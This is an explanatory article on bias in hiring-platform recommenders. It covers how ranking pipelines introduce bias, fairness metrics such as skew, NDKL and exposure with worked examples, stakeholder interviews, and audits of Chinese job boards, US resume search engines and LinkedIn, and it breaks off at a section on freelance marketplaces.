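# Reducing bias in job and candidate recommenders: methods and evidence from hiring platforms

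## What do hiring platforms rank, and where does bias enter?

Hiring platforms are websites and software that bring employers and job seekers together. They include job boards such as Indeed, professional networks such as LinkedIn, and tools that companies use to search the CVs they already hold. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), reports an average of more than 100 candidates per job posting, which is more than most recruiters will read with care. So the platforms rank people and jobs, usually with a machine-learning model that predicts how well a person and a job match.

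Hiring platforms rank job advertisements for job seekers and candidates for recruiters. Kumar, Grosz and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain*, found that researchers study fairness to the job seeker in both cases, but the harm takes a different form in each. A biased candidate ranking puts a woman below an equally suitable man, and the recruiter may never reach her. A biased job recommender gives her a different list of jobs, perhaps with lower salaries, and she cannot see the list that a man with her CV would get.

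Hiring also differs from recommending films or products. A shop can recommend the same film to everybody, but a job goes to one person or a few (Mashayekhi, Li and colleagues, 2022, *A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems*). Moving one candidate up therefore moves another down. A match also depends on both sides, since an application shows only that the job seeker is interested and the employer still has to make an offer. A change in a ranked list therefore affects who gets a job only through several human decisions.

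### One vacancy, from search to hire

Suppose a recruiter uses LinkedIn Recruiter, LinkedIn's search product for recruiters, to find a software engineer who knows machine learning. *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018) describes how the search begins. The recruiter types "software engineer" and "machine learning", which the search engine converts into a standard job title and a standard skill. The recruiter then narrows the search by location or industry.

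The next step is retrieval, the first stage of the ranking system, which selects a limited set of candidates to score. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes the current design for both people search and job search. The system converts queries and profiles into embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together when their meanings are more similar, and retrieves the profiles nearest to the query. A more compute-intensive language model then scores those profiles against the query. Finally, the system applies business rules and policy checks.

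Platforms rank in stages to limit computation. LinkedIn's job search has to be able to score 3.15 million items per second, according to *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025), and a control in the system limits how many items go on to the most compute-heavy scoring. The split matters for fairness because a person whom retrieval misses gets no score, and no later correction of the list can bring that person back. Liang and Cao (2026), who work for the recruiting vendor OpenJobs AI, accordingly treat recall (not missing qualified people) as the main objective in *Mira-Embeddings-V1*, within the number of profiles a recruiter has time to review.

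Some platforms reorder the scored list before the recruiter sees it, to meet a target for how groups are represented. Fairness researchers call this re-ranking, but engineers use the same word for the second scoring pass, which need not involve fairness. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a fairness re-ranking step at LinkedIn that brings the shares of men and women near the top of the list closer to a desired distribution.

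The recruiter then opens some profiles and sends some of those people a message, which LinkedIn calls an InMail. The candidates she picks for contact or interview are the shortlist. As of 2018, LinkedIn's key business measure for the product was positive replies to InMails. Interviews, offers and hires come later, so a platform can have excellent data on replies and much poorer data on who got the job.

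Fabris and colleagues divide hiring into sourcing (finding a pool of candidates), screening, selection and evaluation. They include evaluation, which happens after the hire, because data on how long employees stay and how managers rate them are used to train the models that source and screen the next applicants.

### What the models learn from

A ranking model needs examples of good matches, but nobody has a record of who would have done well in which job. Developers therefore use logged behaviour as a substitute. Mashayekhi and colleagues list views, clicks, applications, chats and favourites among the possibilities. Later stages provide shortlists, interviews, hires and promotions. Each of these labels reflects how people behaved under particular conditions, which were often unequal.

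People can click only on what a system shows them. *FairJob* (2024), which presents a dataset for studying fairness in online job advertising, separates bias in a model's predictions from selection bias in who received which advertisement. Suppose a model treats men and women alike within every advertising campaign, but women mostly receive campaigns for junior jobs. Correcting the predictions within each campaign leaves the overall gap unchanged, and a model trained on such data can widen it. Past clicks may also be an input to the ranking score. *From Query-By-Keyword to Query-By-Example* (2017) lists a result's historical click-through rate among the five most important ranking features in a LinkedIn candidate search system. This can create a feedback loop, in which highly ranked results attract clicks that help keep them highly ranked.

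Contacts reflect recruiters' preferences. In field experiments reviewed by Fabris and colleagues, employers were less likely to contact Black applicants than white applicants with otherwise identical applications. Recruiters also search for narrow credentials, so they miss people who have the right skills but an unusual history. A model that predicts contacts accurately will reproduce both patterns.

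Application data can carry bias even though job seekers decide for themselves where to apply. Stereotypically masculine wording can make an advertisement less attractive to women, and unrealistic requirements discourage people who lack one of them, especially candidates from vulnerable groups. Women also tend to search for work within a smaller area, which may reflect childcare and housework. A job recommender trained on applications can misclassify these responses as lack of interest.

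Bias enters most directly when a model learns from past hires. The standard example is Amazon's hiring algorithm, which favoured male applicants. Kumar and colleagues explain that the company had previously hired more men than women, so the historical data suggested that men were preferable. Using length of employment as the label can also introduce bias, because workers who face harassment or discrimination may leave sooner. A model built to maximise tenure then penalises later applicants from the same group for those early departures.

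Sparse data can also harm candidates, even when nobody has judged them. Fabris and colleagues imagine a mother with a migration background who is looking for work in hospitality. She filled in her profile in a hurry and left out important details, so she places lower in every ranking in which she appears. Her position on the imagined platform also depends on when she last logged in. Frequent users leave more data and get better service, which keeps them active, while poor service leads infrequent users to use the platform even less.

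Newer systems rely less on logged behaviour. LinkedIn trains its job search on relevance labels from a larger "teacher" model, and Liang and Cao use a language model to expand a modest set of real job descriptions into training examples. One reason is that interaction data can be scarce. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) notes that conventional neural rankers typically need vast amounts of it, and counts even a few hundred thousand labels as small. Synthetic labels depend less on what recruiters did in the past and more on a language model's judgement of who fits a job, which may have its own biases.

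### Why deleting the gender field is not enough

Withholding a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as gender, ethnicity or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment, does not necessarily remove bias. Suppose a platform deletes the gender field, but in its old data CVs with a two-year employment gap seldom led to an interview. The model learns to lower the score of CVs with such a gap, and because women do more of the caregiving, the penalty falls mainly on them. A woman who spent two years out of work after the birth of a child loses about as much as she would have if the platform had kept the gender field.

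A career gap in a woman's work history can be a proxy, a feature from which a protected attribute can be guessed. Her first name and the word "waitress" in her work history are also proxies for gender, and postcode is the usual example for ethnicity. Kumar and colleagues report from the legal literature that "blind" algorithms, which receive no protected attributes, often pick up such correlations and can discriminate through them; they also tend to perform worse. Some proxies are easy to give up, such as a first name, which is irrelevant to skill. A career gap is harder to give up because it also reflects recent experience, and a developer who removes every feature that correlates with gender may have little left to rank candidates by.

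### Position bias

Even a small unfairness in scores can have large effects because of position bias, the tendency to look at and choose items because they are near the top of a list. This bias is difficult to measure because a decent ranking puts better items first, and those would attract more clicks anyway. Shuffling the items helps separate the effect of position from that of quality. Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) did this with research article recommendations in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*. The system delivered ten million recommendations and randomly chose which sets to shuffle, and the researchers compared click rates rank by rank. They found a strong relationship between an item's rank and whether users clicked on it. However, a recruiter with a post to fill may search further down a list than these users, who were looking for articles.

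*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that on a platform for spot work (short one-off jobs), the probability of a user marking a recommended job as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points from position 1 to position 16. The platform did not randomise the order within the list, so some of that drop may have occurred because better jobs were placed nearer the top.

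Candidates with similar scores can receive very different amounts of attention. If a search page holds 25 results, the candidates ranked 25th and 26th may have nearly identical scores, but a recruiter who stops at the end of the page will see only the 25th. Researchers use "exposure" to mean the attention a person or group can expect from its positions in a ranking. A group that scores slightly lower across many searches may lose a disproportionately large amount of exposure.

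### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

"Bias" can mean that a system treats people differently or that its results differ between groups, and the law separates the two. In the European Union, a company that refuses to recruit people of a certain ethnicity commits direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage and the company cannot justify it. Fabris and colleagues give the example of a cleaning company that rejects every application with a spelling error, in a place where applicants with an immigrant background make more of them. Most of the immigrant applicants fail the rule, and the company cannot justify it because spelling has no bearing on cleaning. A law firm could probably justify the same rule. The corresponding American terms are disparate treatment, which requires proof of intent, and disparate impact,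 which does not.

The distinction between equal treatment and equal results matters as much for the remedies as for the harm, and it underlies much of the disagreement over which corrections are acceptable. Deleting the gender field treats men and women the same but may leave their results as far apart as before. Re-ranking by gender can even out the results, but it takes each candidate's gender into account.

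Developers can intervene in three places. They can change the data, for instance by balancing the number of men and women among the successful examples before training. They can change the model so that its scores depend less on a protected attribute. Or they can leave both unchanged and reorder the finished list. Here, "debiasing" means changing the data or the model, and "re-ranking" means changing the finished list.

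### What would count as success

Whether an intervention works depends on whether one measures the list itself (which people or jobs appear in it, and how high), the choices people make from it, such as a recruiter's contacts and shortlists or a job seeker's applications, or the resulting hires. Improvement at one level may not carry over to the next, since a recruiter can skip the candidates whom re-ranking moved up. When Geyik and colleagues tested their method on live LinkedIn searches, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, and the business metrics showed no statistically significant change. The increase shows that the lists changed, but the business metrics measure overall activity, which could stay flat whether or not it shifted towards women.

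Neither survey reports how many studies examine what happens after the ranked list is produced. Kumar and colleagues tabulate 22 studies: 15 on candidate ranking, six on job recommenders and one on both. Thirteen of the 22 include some method of correcting bias. The table gives each study's data, definition of fairness, metrics and protected attributes, but has no column for recruiters' choices or hires.

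Of the 21 fairness measures that Fabris and colleagues compare, only one belongs to the family concerned with downstream benefit or harm. It matches each candidate to the nearest vacancy, assigns them the average wage for that role and compares men with women. The calculation does not use actual applications or earnings, so even this measure describes the recommendations rather than their effects. Of the 20 datasets in their survey, 11 cover sourcing, eight screening and one evaluation. None covers selection, the stage at which employers interview people and make offers. A few record callbacks, offers or hires, but these result from decisions employers had already made and cannot show whom a recruiter would have chosen from a fairer list.

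## How is unfairness in a ranking measured?

Most measures of unfairness in a ranking compare groups, for instance by how many men and women reach the top of the list. They differ in what they count and whom they compare, so the same list can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. In the following example, a model has scored ten qualified candidates, six men and four women, and the platform lists them in order of score.

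| Rank | Candidate | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Man | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Man | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 7 | Woman | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 8 | Man | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 9 | Woman | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 10 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.29 |

The attention weights matter only for the measures of exposure and divergence further on.

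### Selection rates

The simplest measures set a cut-off in the ranking and count everyone above it as selected. Here the cut-off is the top five places, which include one of the four women (a selection rate of 25%) and four of the six men (67%).

Demographic parity requires the two rates to be equal:

P(selected | woman) = P(selected | man)

The left side is the probability of selection for a woman and the right side the probability for a man. This takes no account of qualifications. As Geyik and colleagues point out, demographic parity among all candidates would require the same gender mix at the top of every search, whatever the job. The conditional form compares only people who are alike in some respect x, such as years of experience:

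P(selected | woman, x) = P(selected | man, x), for every value of x

Whoever chooses which characteristics to hold equal when comparing groups decides which differences are acceptable. If women have less experience because employers passed them over, comparing women and men with equal experience leaves that disadvantage out of the measure.

Equal opportunity makes the comparison among qualified people:

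P(selected | woman, qualified) = P(selected | man, qualified)

Nobody has a record of who would do the job well, so researchers need a substitute. Geyik and colleagues count everyone who matches the recruiter's search criteria as qualified. Equal opportunity then becomes conditional demographic parity, where x is a match with the search. All ten candidates in the example count as qualified, so the list misses equal opportunity by 42 percentage points.

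Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives the selection-rate ratio, here 0.25 / 0.67, or about 0.38. Under US guidelines from 1978, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the rate of the most-selected group as evidence of adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The ratio in this example is well below that threshold.

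The 80% rule is only a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. For example, a lottery that picked five people from the ten-candidate list would pick one woman or none about 26% of the time. One such list is therefore weak evidence of bias, but the same pattern over a thousand searches would be strong evidence.

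The EEOC may rescind the guidelines. Its regulatory agenda includes this as an intention, which does not change the law, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. Researchers could keep using the ratio even if the guidelines were rescinded.

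Some studies subtract the rates instead of dividing them. A difference may be easier to interpret, but Fabris and colleagues warn that it makes large disparities look small when few people are selected, which is normal on a hiring platform. Suppose 1% of qualified men and 0.2% of qualified women reach the first page. The difference is only 0.8 percentage points, although a qualified man is five times as likely to appear there.

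Both calculations also depend on the cut-off. In the example, the selection-rate ratio is 0 for the top four, 0.38 for the top five, 0.50 for the top eight and 1 for all ten. One solution is to report the largest gap at any cut-off. The survey by Fabris and colleagues includes such a measure, extended equality of opportunity, which compares the scores of qualified people in two groups at every possible threshold. In the example, the largest gap is at the top four, which include 67% of the men and none of the women.

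### Skew and divergence from a target

A second approach starts from a target share for each group and checks how closely the list matches it. Geyik and colleagues define skew for a group in the top k places as:

skew = ln(group's share of the top k / group's target share)

Women are 40% of the qualified candidates, so their target share is 40%. They hold one of the top five places, or 20%, so their skew is ln(0.20 / 0.40) = -0.69. A skew of zero would mean they had exactly their target share. Men hold 80% of those places against a target of 60%, so their skew is ln(0.80 / 0.60) = 0.29. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so a group with half its target share gets -0.69 and a group with twice its target share gets +0.69.

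MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group, here -0.69, and measures the worst under-representation in the list. MaxSkew is the highest, here 0.29. The shares of all groups add up to 100%, so one group can exceed its target only if another falls short, and MinSkew is never above zero. If half the searches under-represent women and the other half under-represent men by the same amount, average MinSkew is clearly negative even though neither gender is under-represented overall. A platform has to average the skew for women to find out whether they are under-represented overall.

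Skew at one cut-off ignores the order of candidates within it, so Geyik and colleagues also check the top one, top two, top three and so on. They call a ranking feasible if each group holds at least its target share of the places, rounded down, at every one of these lengths. If the target for women is 40%, there should be at least one woman in the top three, two in the top five and three in the top eight. The example falls short in the top three, four, five, six and eight.

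Normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence, or NDKL, combines the deviations at all lengths into one number. KL-divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far one distribution is from another. For the top i places it is:

d(i) = sum over groups of [share in top i × ln(share in top i / target share)]

This is the average skew of the groups, weighted by their shares of the list. For the top five it comes to 0.8 × 0.29 + 0.2 × (-0.69), or about 0.09. For each of the first four lengths, which contain only men, it is ln(1 / 0.6) = 0.51. NDKL then averages these values, giving more weight to the top of the list:

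NDKL = (1/Z) × sum over i of [d(i) / log₂(i + 1)]

Z is the sum of the attention weights in the table, 1 / log₂(i + 1). The example's NDKL is 0.31, and more than 90% of that comes from the first four lengths.

A perfect NDKL score is zero, but a short list cannot reach it because the first place goes to one person, who is either male or female. In the example, that place alone adds at least 0.11 to the score, whatever the order of the other nine. NDKL also does not show which group is disadvantaged. With a 50% target, a list that favours men gets the same score as its mirror image that favours women. NDKL is more useful for comparing two rankings of the same candidates than for judging whether one ranking is acceptable.

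The printed NDKL formula also differs between studies, so their values may not be comparable. Geyik and colleagues put the two distributions in one order, and Fabris and colleagues reverse it. KL-divergence is not symmetrical, and in the reversed form a list with no women in its top four places would have infinite NDKL.

### Exposure

Researchers estimate a group's exposure by giving each position in the ranking a weight that decreases down the list, often 1 / log₂(rank + 1), and adding up the weights of the positions the group holds. For example, if four of ten ranked candidates are women and their weights sum to 1.31 out of a total of 4.54, women get about 29% of the exposure although they are 40% of the candidates.

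Two papers from 2018 turned this idea into fairness requirements. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims proposed several, including that groups should receive exposure in proportion to their merit. If the scores stand for merit, the example fails this test, because the women's average score is 9% below the men's (0.80 against 0.89) but their average exposure is 39% lower. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum applied a similar principle to individuals over a series of rankings, so that two equally good candidates who cannot both be first in one list can take turns.

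These results depend on the assumed weights. A recruiter who reads only the first five profiles, all with equal care, gives women 20% of her attention, while one who reads all ten this way gives them 40%. The logarithmic weights give a figure in between. A platform with data on where its recruiters stop reading could use weights based on that data instead.

Skew and exposure can lead to opposite conclusions about the same ranking. Suppose the woman in fifth place moves to first and the four men above her each drop one place. Women still hold one of the top five places, so their skew is still -0.69, but their share of exposure rises to 42%, slightly above the target. Skew is more relevant if the recruiter contacts everyone on a five-person page, since the number of women on the page is then what matters. If she contacts the first suitable person she finds, exposure is more relevant because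 first place is worth more than the rest of the page.

### Which candidates belong in the comparison?

Skew and selection rates both compare the top of the list with a set of people called the reference pool. The table below keeps the same top five, four men and one woman, and changes only the pool. The first row assumes that the platform has equal numbers of male and female users. The last row assumes that retrieval missed the women in ninth and tenth place and returned the other eight candidates.

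| Reference pool | Women in pool | Women's skew, top five | Selection-rate ratio, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50% | -0.92 | 0.25 |
| Ten qualified candidates | 40% | -0.69 | 0.38 |
| Eight retrieved candidates | 25% | -0.22 | 0.75 |

The recruiter sees the same five people in every case. In the last row, the ratio almost meets the 80% rule because the system left out two qualified women before ranking began. Measuring against the retrieved candidates can show whether the ranking step adds bias, but it misses any bias in retrieval. Measuring against all users counts every difference in who trains for which occupation as bias in the ranking.

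LinkedIn based its target on the people who meet the recruiter's search criteria. Geyik and colleagues argue that this is easy to explain and gives recruiters a consistent experience. For example, a recruiter who looks up the gender mix of sales associates in Anchorage will find the same mix at the top of her search. But the criteria themselves can be biased. If a recruiter asks for a credential that few women hold, the target for women falls, and a list with few women will still count as representative. The target could also come from a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment, which would not change with each search.

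Outside auditors often cannot see the pool. An advertiser, for example, may learn that 30% of the people who saw a job advertisement were women, but not how many women were online and could have seen it. Without that number, the advertiser cannot calculate the selection rate for women. When auditors can see candidates' profiles, they can fit a regression that predicts the logarithm of each person's rank from skills, education and gender. The coefficient for gender estimates how much lower women rank than men with similar recorded qualifications. Like every group measure, this regression requires the auditor to know or guess each candidate's gender.

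### Groups and individuals

Group fairness requires groups to have similar results. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment. In *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023) give the example of candidates with similar qualifications ranking close together. Measures of individual fairness are rare in hiring research. Fabris and colleagues found only one article that used them.

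The two ideas conflict in the ten-candidate list. To have two women in the top five, the platform would have to place the woman who scored 0.82 above at least one man who scored 0.84 or more. If the scores are accurate, that treats him worse than a less qualified person. If the model's scores for women are a few hundredths of a point too low, she may be the better candidate, and the change would bring the list closer to individual fairness. The disagreement is partly about the fact of whether a score means the same for a woman as for a man, and partly about values, because some people would want a representative list even if every score were correct. Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed more than 160 publications on fair recommendation and found that most did not make clear which normative claim they were addressing.

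A related measure tests whether a ranking model could treat people differently by gender. Researchers train a second model to guess gender from the data the ranking model uses, then report the second model's AUC. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the model separates women from men perfectly. A high AUC means the data contains proxies for gender, but it does not show whether the ranking model uses them to women's disadvantage.

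### Measures for job recommenders

For a job recommender, the question is which jobs each group sees. Counting places is less informative here, because a woman and a man may both get ten recommendations of very different quality. Researchers can instead compare the jobs themselves. The salary difference that Fabris and colleagues describe is:

salary difference = average wage of jobs matched to women - average wage of jobs matched to men

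The measure compares women and men in the same industry, using only the pay of each person's best-fitting vacancy. It also works for a whole list if one first averages the pay of the jobs on it, perhaps giving more weight to those ranked higher.

Weekly hours or distance from home can replace pay in this formula, but the results are harder to interpret. Higher pay is better for almost everyone, while a nearby part-time job may suit one parent and be a poor offer for another who wants full-time work. If women see jobs closer to home, the system may be applying a limit they set, or it may be predicting from other women's behaviour that they will not travel. Comparing women and men who asked for the same hours and search radius helps to separate these two explanations. A comparison of all women with all men shows the total gap, including any part due to their own search settings.

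Other measures compare how accurate the recommender is for each group. One is the share of the jobs people later applied for that the system had placed in its top ten, calculated separately for men and women. For models that predict a score, researchers compare the average error for each group, but they can miss unfairness if they ignore the sign of the errors. If a model overrates every man by 0.05 and underrates every woman by 0.05, the average absolute error is the same for both groups, while the average signed error differs by 0.10 in men's favour.

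A recommender can also be equally accurate for women and men but show women lower-paid jobs. If women mostly clicked on lower-paid jobs in the past, a recommender can predict those clicks perfectly and continue to show them such jobs. Comparing accuracy by group would not reveal this gap, but comparing the pay of the jobs shown to each group would.

### What job seekers, recruiters and companies want

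Few researchers have asked the people affected which kind of fairness they want. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) reports interviews with 40 people connected with Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal. They were ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and representatives of five companies. Jobindex's recommender suggests candidates from a database of more than 160,000 CVs, and the company's recruiters contact those they shortlist.

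Most interviewees described fairness in terms of individuals, saying that anyone with the right qualifications should have the same chance, whatever their age, gender or origin. But they disagreed on what counts as a qualification. One sales employee included personality, and another included cultural fit, or how well a person would suit the existing team. This affects measurement because the definition of "qualified" determines the reference pool, the group a ranking is compared with. If "qualified" includes fitting in with a mostly male team, fewer women will qualify, and a list with few women will look representative.

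Each group also had its own concerns. Several job seekers wanted a proper rejection with reasons, which no measure of a ranked list can capture. One recruiter thought it unfair to waste candidates' time on jobs that would not interview them. Two sales managers wanted small companies to reach the same candidates as large ones, and one of them suspected that recruiters work harder for big brands. Kaya and Bogers suggest measuring this by comparing the average number of candidates contacted for companies of different sizes.

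When the interviewers then asked how to judge whether a list of 20 recommended candidates was fair, people talked more about groups. Many wanted to compare the list with the pool of qualified candidates. One recruiter said that 18 women among 20 would be a problem if the pool were evenly split, and a job seeker pointed out that a list of nurses with equal numbers of men and women would over-represent men. Only one of the 40 interviewees fully supported equal quotas, although a company representative thought they might be necessary in some fields. Recruiters also stressed the order of the list, and one admitted to getting distracted at around the twentieth CV.

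Kaya and Bogers conclude that conditional demographic parity fits these views best, with skew used to account for rank. The interview may partly explain the shift from individuals to groups. After people had given their own definition, the interviewers read out one about systems that perform differently for different groups, then described a list with only men at the top. The sample was also narrow, since seven of the nine job seekers were men and most companies the researchers approached declined to take part or did not have time.

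Kaya and Bogers drew a definition of fairness to job seekers from the interviews that extends beyond the list. It requires that all qualified candidates have the same probability of being shown to recruiters, being contacted or applying, regardless of their protected attributes. One recruiter suggested checking who applied, and a job seeker suggested looking at the people who were not shortlisted. If a platform records who was contacted and who applied, it can calculate selection rates for those steps with the same formulas.

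## How much bias have audits of hiring platforms found?

Outside researchers rarely see whom recruiters contacted, so they audit hiring platforms by using them as a job seeker or recruiter would and analysing the results. Most of the gender gaps they have found are small on average but vary between platforms, occupations and cities.

### Two ways to audit a platform

In the first design, researchers create two fictitious job seekers, identical except for one attribute such as gender, and compare the jobs the platform recommends to them. A difference within one pair is weak evidence of bias, because a platform may deliberately spread good vacancies among similar applicants. But if the platform consistently recommends lower-paid jobs to the women across hundreds of pairs, gender must be the cause.

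Audits that use paired profiles miss some kinds of bias because the two profiles differ only in the trait being tested. If a platform penalises career gaps, for example, a man and a woman with the same work history receive the same recommendations, even though the penalty harms more women than men. The profiles are also fictitious, so these audits cannot measure bias in who gets hired.

The second design uses real search results. Researchers search for candidates, record the rankings, infer each person's gender from a name or photograph, and use regression to compare people with similar CVs. This design covers real careers, including career gaps. But researchers cannot use it to prove that gender caused a difference in rank, because the platform may use information they cannot see, such as how often a candidate answers recruiters' messages. The estimate also leaves out any disadvantage already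 reflected in control variables such as experience.

### Job recommendations on four Chinese job boards

In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) used paired profiles to audit China's four largest job boards, which together have more than 100 million active job seekers a month. They created 2,240 profiles, half male and half female. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, experience, current job and desired job, and differed only in declared gender and a name to match. On each board, the profiles covered 35 types of job in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

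The researchers published both profiles in a pair at the same time and immediately recorded the board's job recommendations. They then logged in three more times, at two-week intervals. Each time, they applied to the top ten jobs on each profile's list and then recorded the new recommendations. In total, they collected 177,320 recommendations in 2020 and 2021.

About 88 of every 100 recommendations were for jobs that the board showed to both the male and female profiles in a pair, and the other 12 were for jobs that it showed to only one of them. The size of the gender gap depends on whether one counts all 100 recommendations or only those 12.

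| Jobs recommended to women, compared with men | Jobs shown to only one of the pair | All recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.54% lower | 0.2% lower |
| Experience requested | 7.19% less | 0.9% less |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.576 standard deviations more | 0.072 standard deviations more |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.132 standard deviations less | 0.016 standard deviations less |

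Zhang and Kuhn have reported two very different figures for the gender gap in wording. In the abstract of the 2024 version of their paper, they reported that women's jobs contained 0.58 standard deviations more stereotypically female content, counting only the jobs shown to one gender. The 2025 abstract gives 0.07 because it also counts the jobs shown to both, where the gap is zero (12.4% of 0.576 is about 0.07). The smaller number better summarizes how much a woman's list differs from a man's.

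The researchers checked the 172 most common terms in the advertisements for gender stereotypes, using four sources: published word lists, a survey on an American platform, a survey on a Chinese one, and ChatGPT. Each term got a female score, which was the number of sources in which it was stereotypically female, and a male score counted the same way. Requests for patience, carefulness or a certain figure were more common in jobs shown only to women, while mentions of leadership and night work were more common in jobs shown only to men. Maternity leave and regular working hours, which some job seekers would welcome, were also more common in the jobs shown only to women, so not all of these differences are to women's disadvantage.

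Most of the gap came from matching on gender. The differences in experience, firm size and wording were already present in the first lists, before the profiles had applied for any jobs or recruiters could have reacted to them. At that point a board could use only the contents of the profile, and the two profiles differed only in gender and name. The experiment cannot separate the effects of gender and name, but Zhang and Kuhn think the boards used the declared gender, since the field is mandatory and China permits its use in job recommendations. The pay gap was not statistically significant in the first lists alone, which make up only about 15% of the data on one-gender jobs.

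Later behaviour had a smaller effect. Over six weeks, the gap in stereotypically female wording grew from about 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations, perhaps because the boards learned from the profiles' applications and from recruiters' reactions. The gaps in pay, experience and firm size showed no clear trend. Real job seekers could behave differently from the profiles. If a woman ignores stereotyped suggestions, for example, the system may learn to stop making them.

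The audit probably understates how far recommendations can differ, because both profiles in a pair asked for the same narrow type of job. A board that steered women from engineering towards administration when they hadn't specified a job type would still look fair in this test if it followed stated choices.

### Candidate search on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder

The best-known early audit of candidate rankings used real CVs. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018) searched for 35 job titles in 20 US cities on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, and collected results on about 855,000 candidates. They estimated how likely each candidate was to be male and tested whether this predicted rank after accounting for job title, education, experience and how recently the candidate had updated their CV.

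They ran this regression 12 times, using the top 100 and the top 1,000 results from each site, first with all candidates and then with a matched sample. The matched sample compares men and women in the same categories, such as people with five to eight years of experience who searched for work in the same city. Men ranked higher in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in 11.

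The effect of gender on ranking was small. Among matched candidates in the top 100, women ranked about 4% lower than men on each site, so a woman would be about 52nd if a similar man was 50th. Job title mattered much more. On Monster, a candidate whose current title fully matched the search would be about 22nd if an otherwise similar candidate with an unrelated title was 50th.

Raw rankings can be misleading. In CareerBuilder's top 1,000, the average man ranked 38 places above the average woman, but after matching the difference was less than one place, so nearly all of the raw gap came from differences in jobs, cities and CVs. On Indeed, matched women in the top 1,000 had a slightly better average position than matched men (481 against 484). Men still came out ahead in the regression, probably because it used the logarithm of rank, which gives more weight to differences near the top.

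In separate controlled experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the three sites did not use a candidate's inferred gender directly. The remaining gap must have come from proxies for gender or from information the researchers could not observe. On the Chinese job boards, by contrast, the profiles' gender itself changed the recommendations.

A small average can also hide large differences between searches. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, a 2019 reanalysis of 412 of these result lists, found that men and women were balanced overall, but the gender mix varied widely between searches. Some of that variation reflects the proportions of men and women in each occupation, so it is not evidence of biased ranking on its own.

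### A newer audit of LinkedIn

The figures for Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder describe systems that are now at least eight years old. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence on candidate search. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran 78 searches from New York and recorded the rankings of about 26,000 people. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and the inferred genders matched their manual labels in 95% of the cases they checked.

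In nearly every search for a specific vacancy, the first 25 results contained a smaller share of women than the full list of candidates. The difference had almost disappeared by around the 100th result. Results for broad occupations were more mixed, with women scarce near the top in searches for software developers and civil engineers, and men scarce in searches for human resources managers and interior designers.

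The researchers also calculated MinSkew, the skew of whichever group falls furthest below its target. It averaged -0.36 for the top 25 and -0.21 for the top 100. LinkedIn's researchers had reported an average of -0.011 for the top 100 in 2019, after they introduced re-ranking by gender. A MinSkew of -0.21 means the group had about 81% of its target share, compared with 99% in LinkedIn's report.

These averages show that the lists were further from their targets than LinkedIn had reported, but they exaggerate the bias against women because chance alone can make MinSkew negative. If 30% of the candidates were women and LinkedIn ordered everyone at random, the average for the top 25 would still be about -0.2. Women were the group below its target in nearly every search for a specific vacancy, which is stronger evidence of bias. However, the eight searches with the most complete data were all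 for technology jobs, so they provide little evidence about nursing or sales.

Women's positions were also less stable. When the researchers repeated searches over five days, the share of women who dropped out of the top 25 was about 7 percentage points higher than the share of men. The researchers could not tell whether people dropped out because they had found jobs or because LinkedIn had reordered the list.

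The audit had to use Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of LinkedIn's product that hides people outside the user's extended network. The researchers also tried to create fictitious candidates, which would have allowed a paired test, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered this. The software they used to estimate race was too unreliable for firm conclusions. Even after they reduced race to two categories, it agreed with human labellers only 72% of the time.

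### Freelance marketplaces

On freelance marketplaces, customers choose workers from a ranked list without a recruiter. In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) collected data in late 2015 on 3,707 workers on TaskRabbit, which offers household jobs such as cleaning and moving, and 9,788 on Fiverr, which offers online work such as translation. Paid labellers judged each worker's gender and race from the profile picture, as a customer might.

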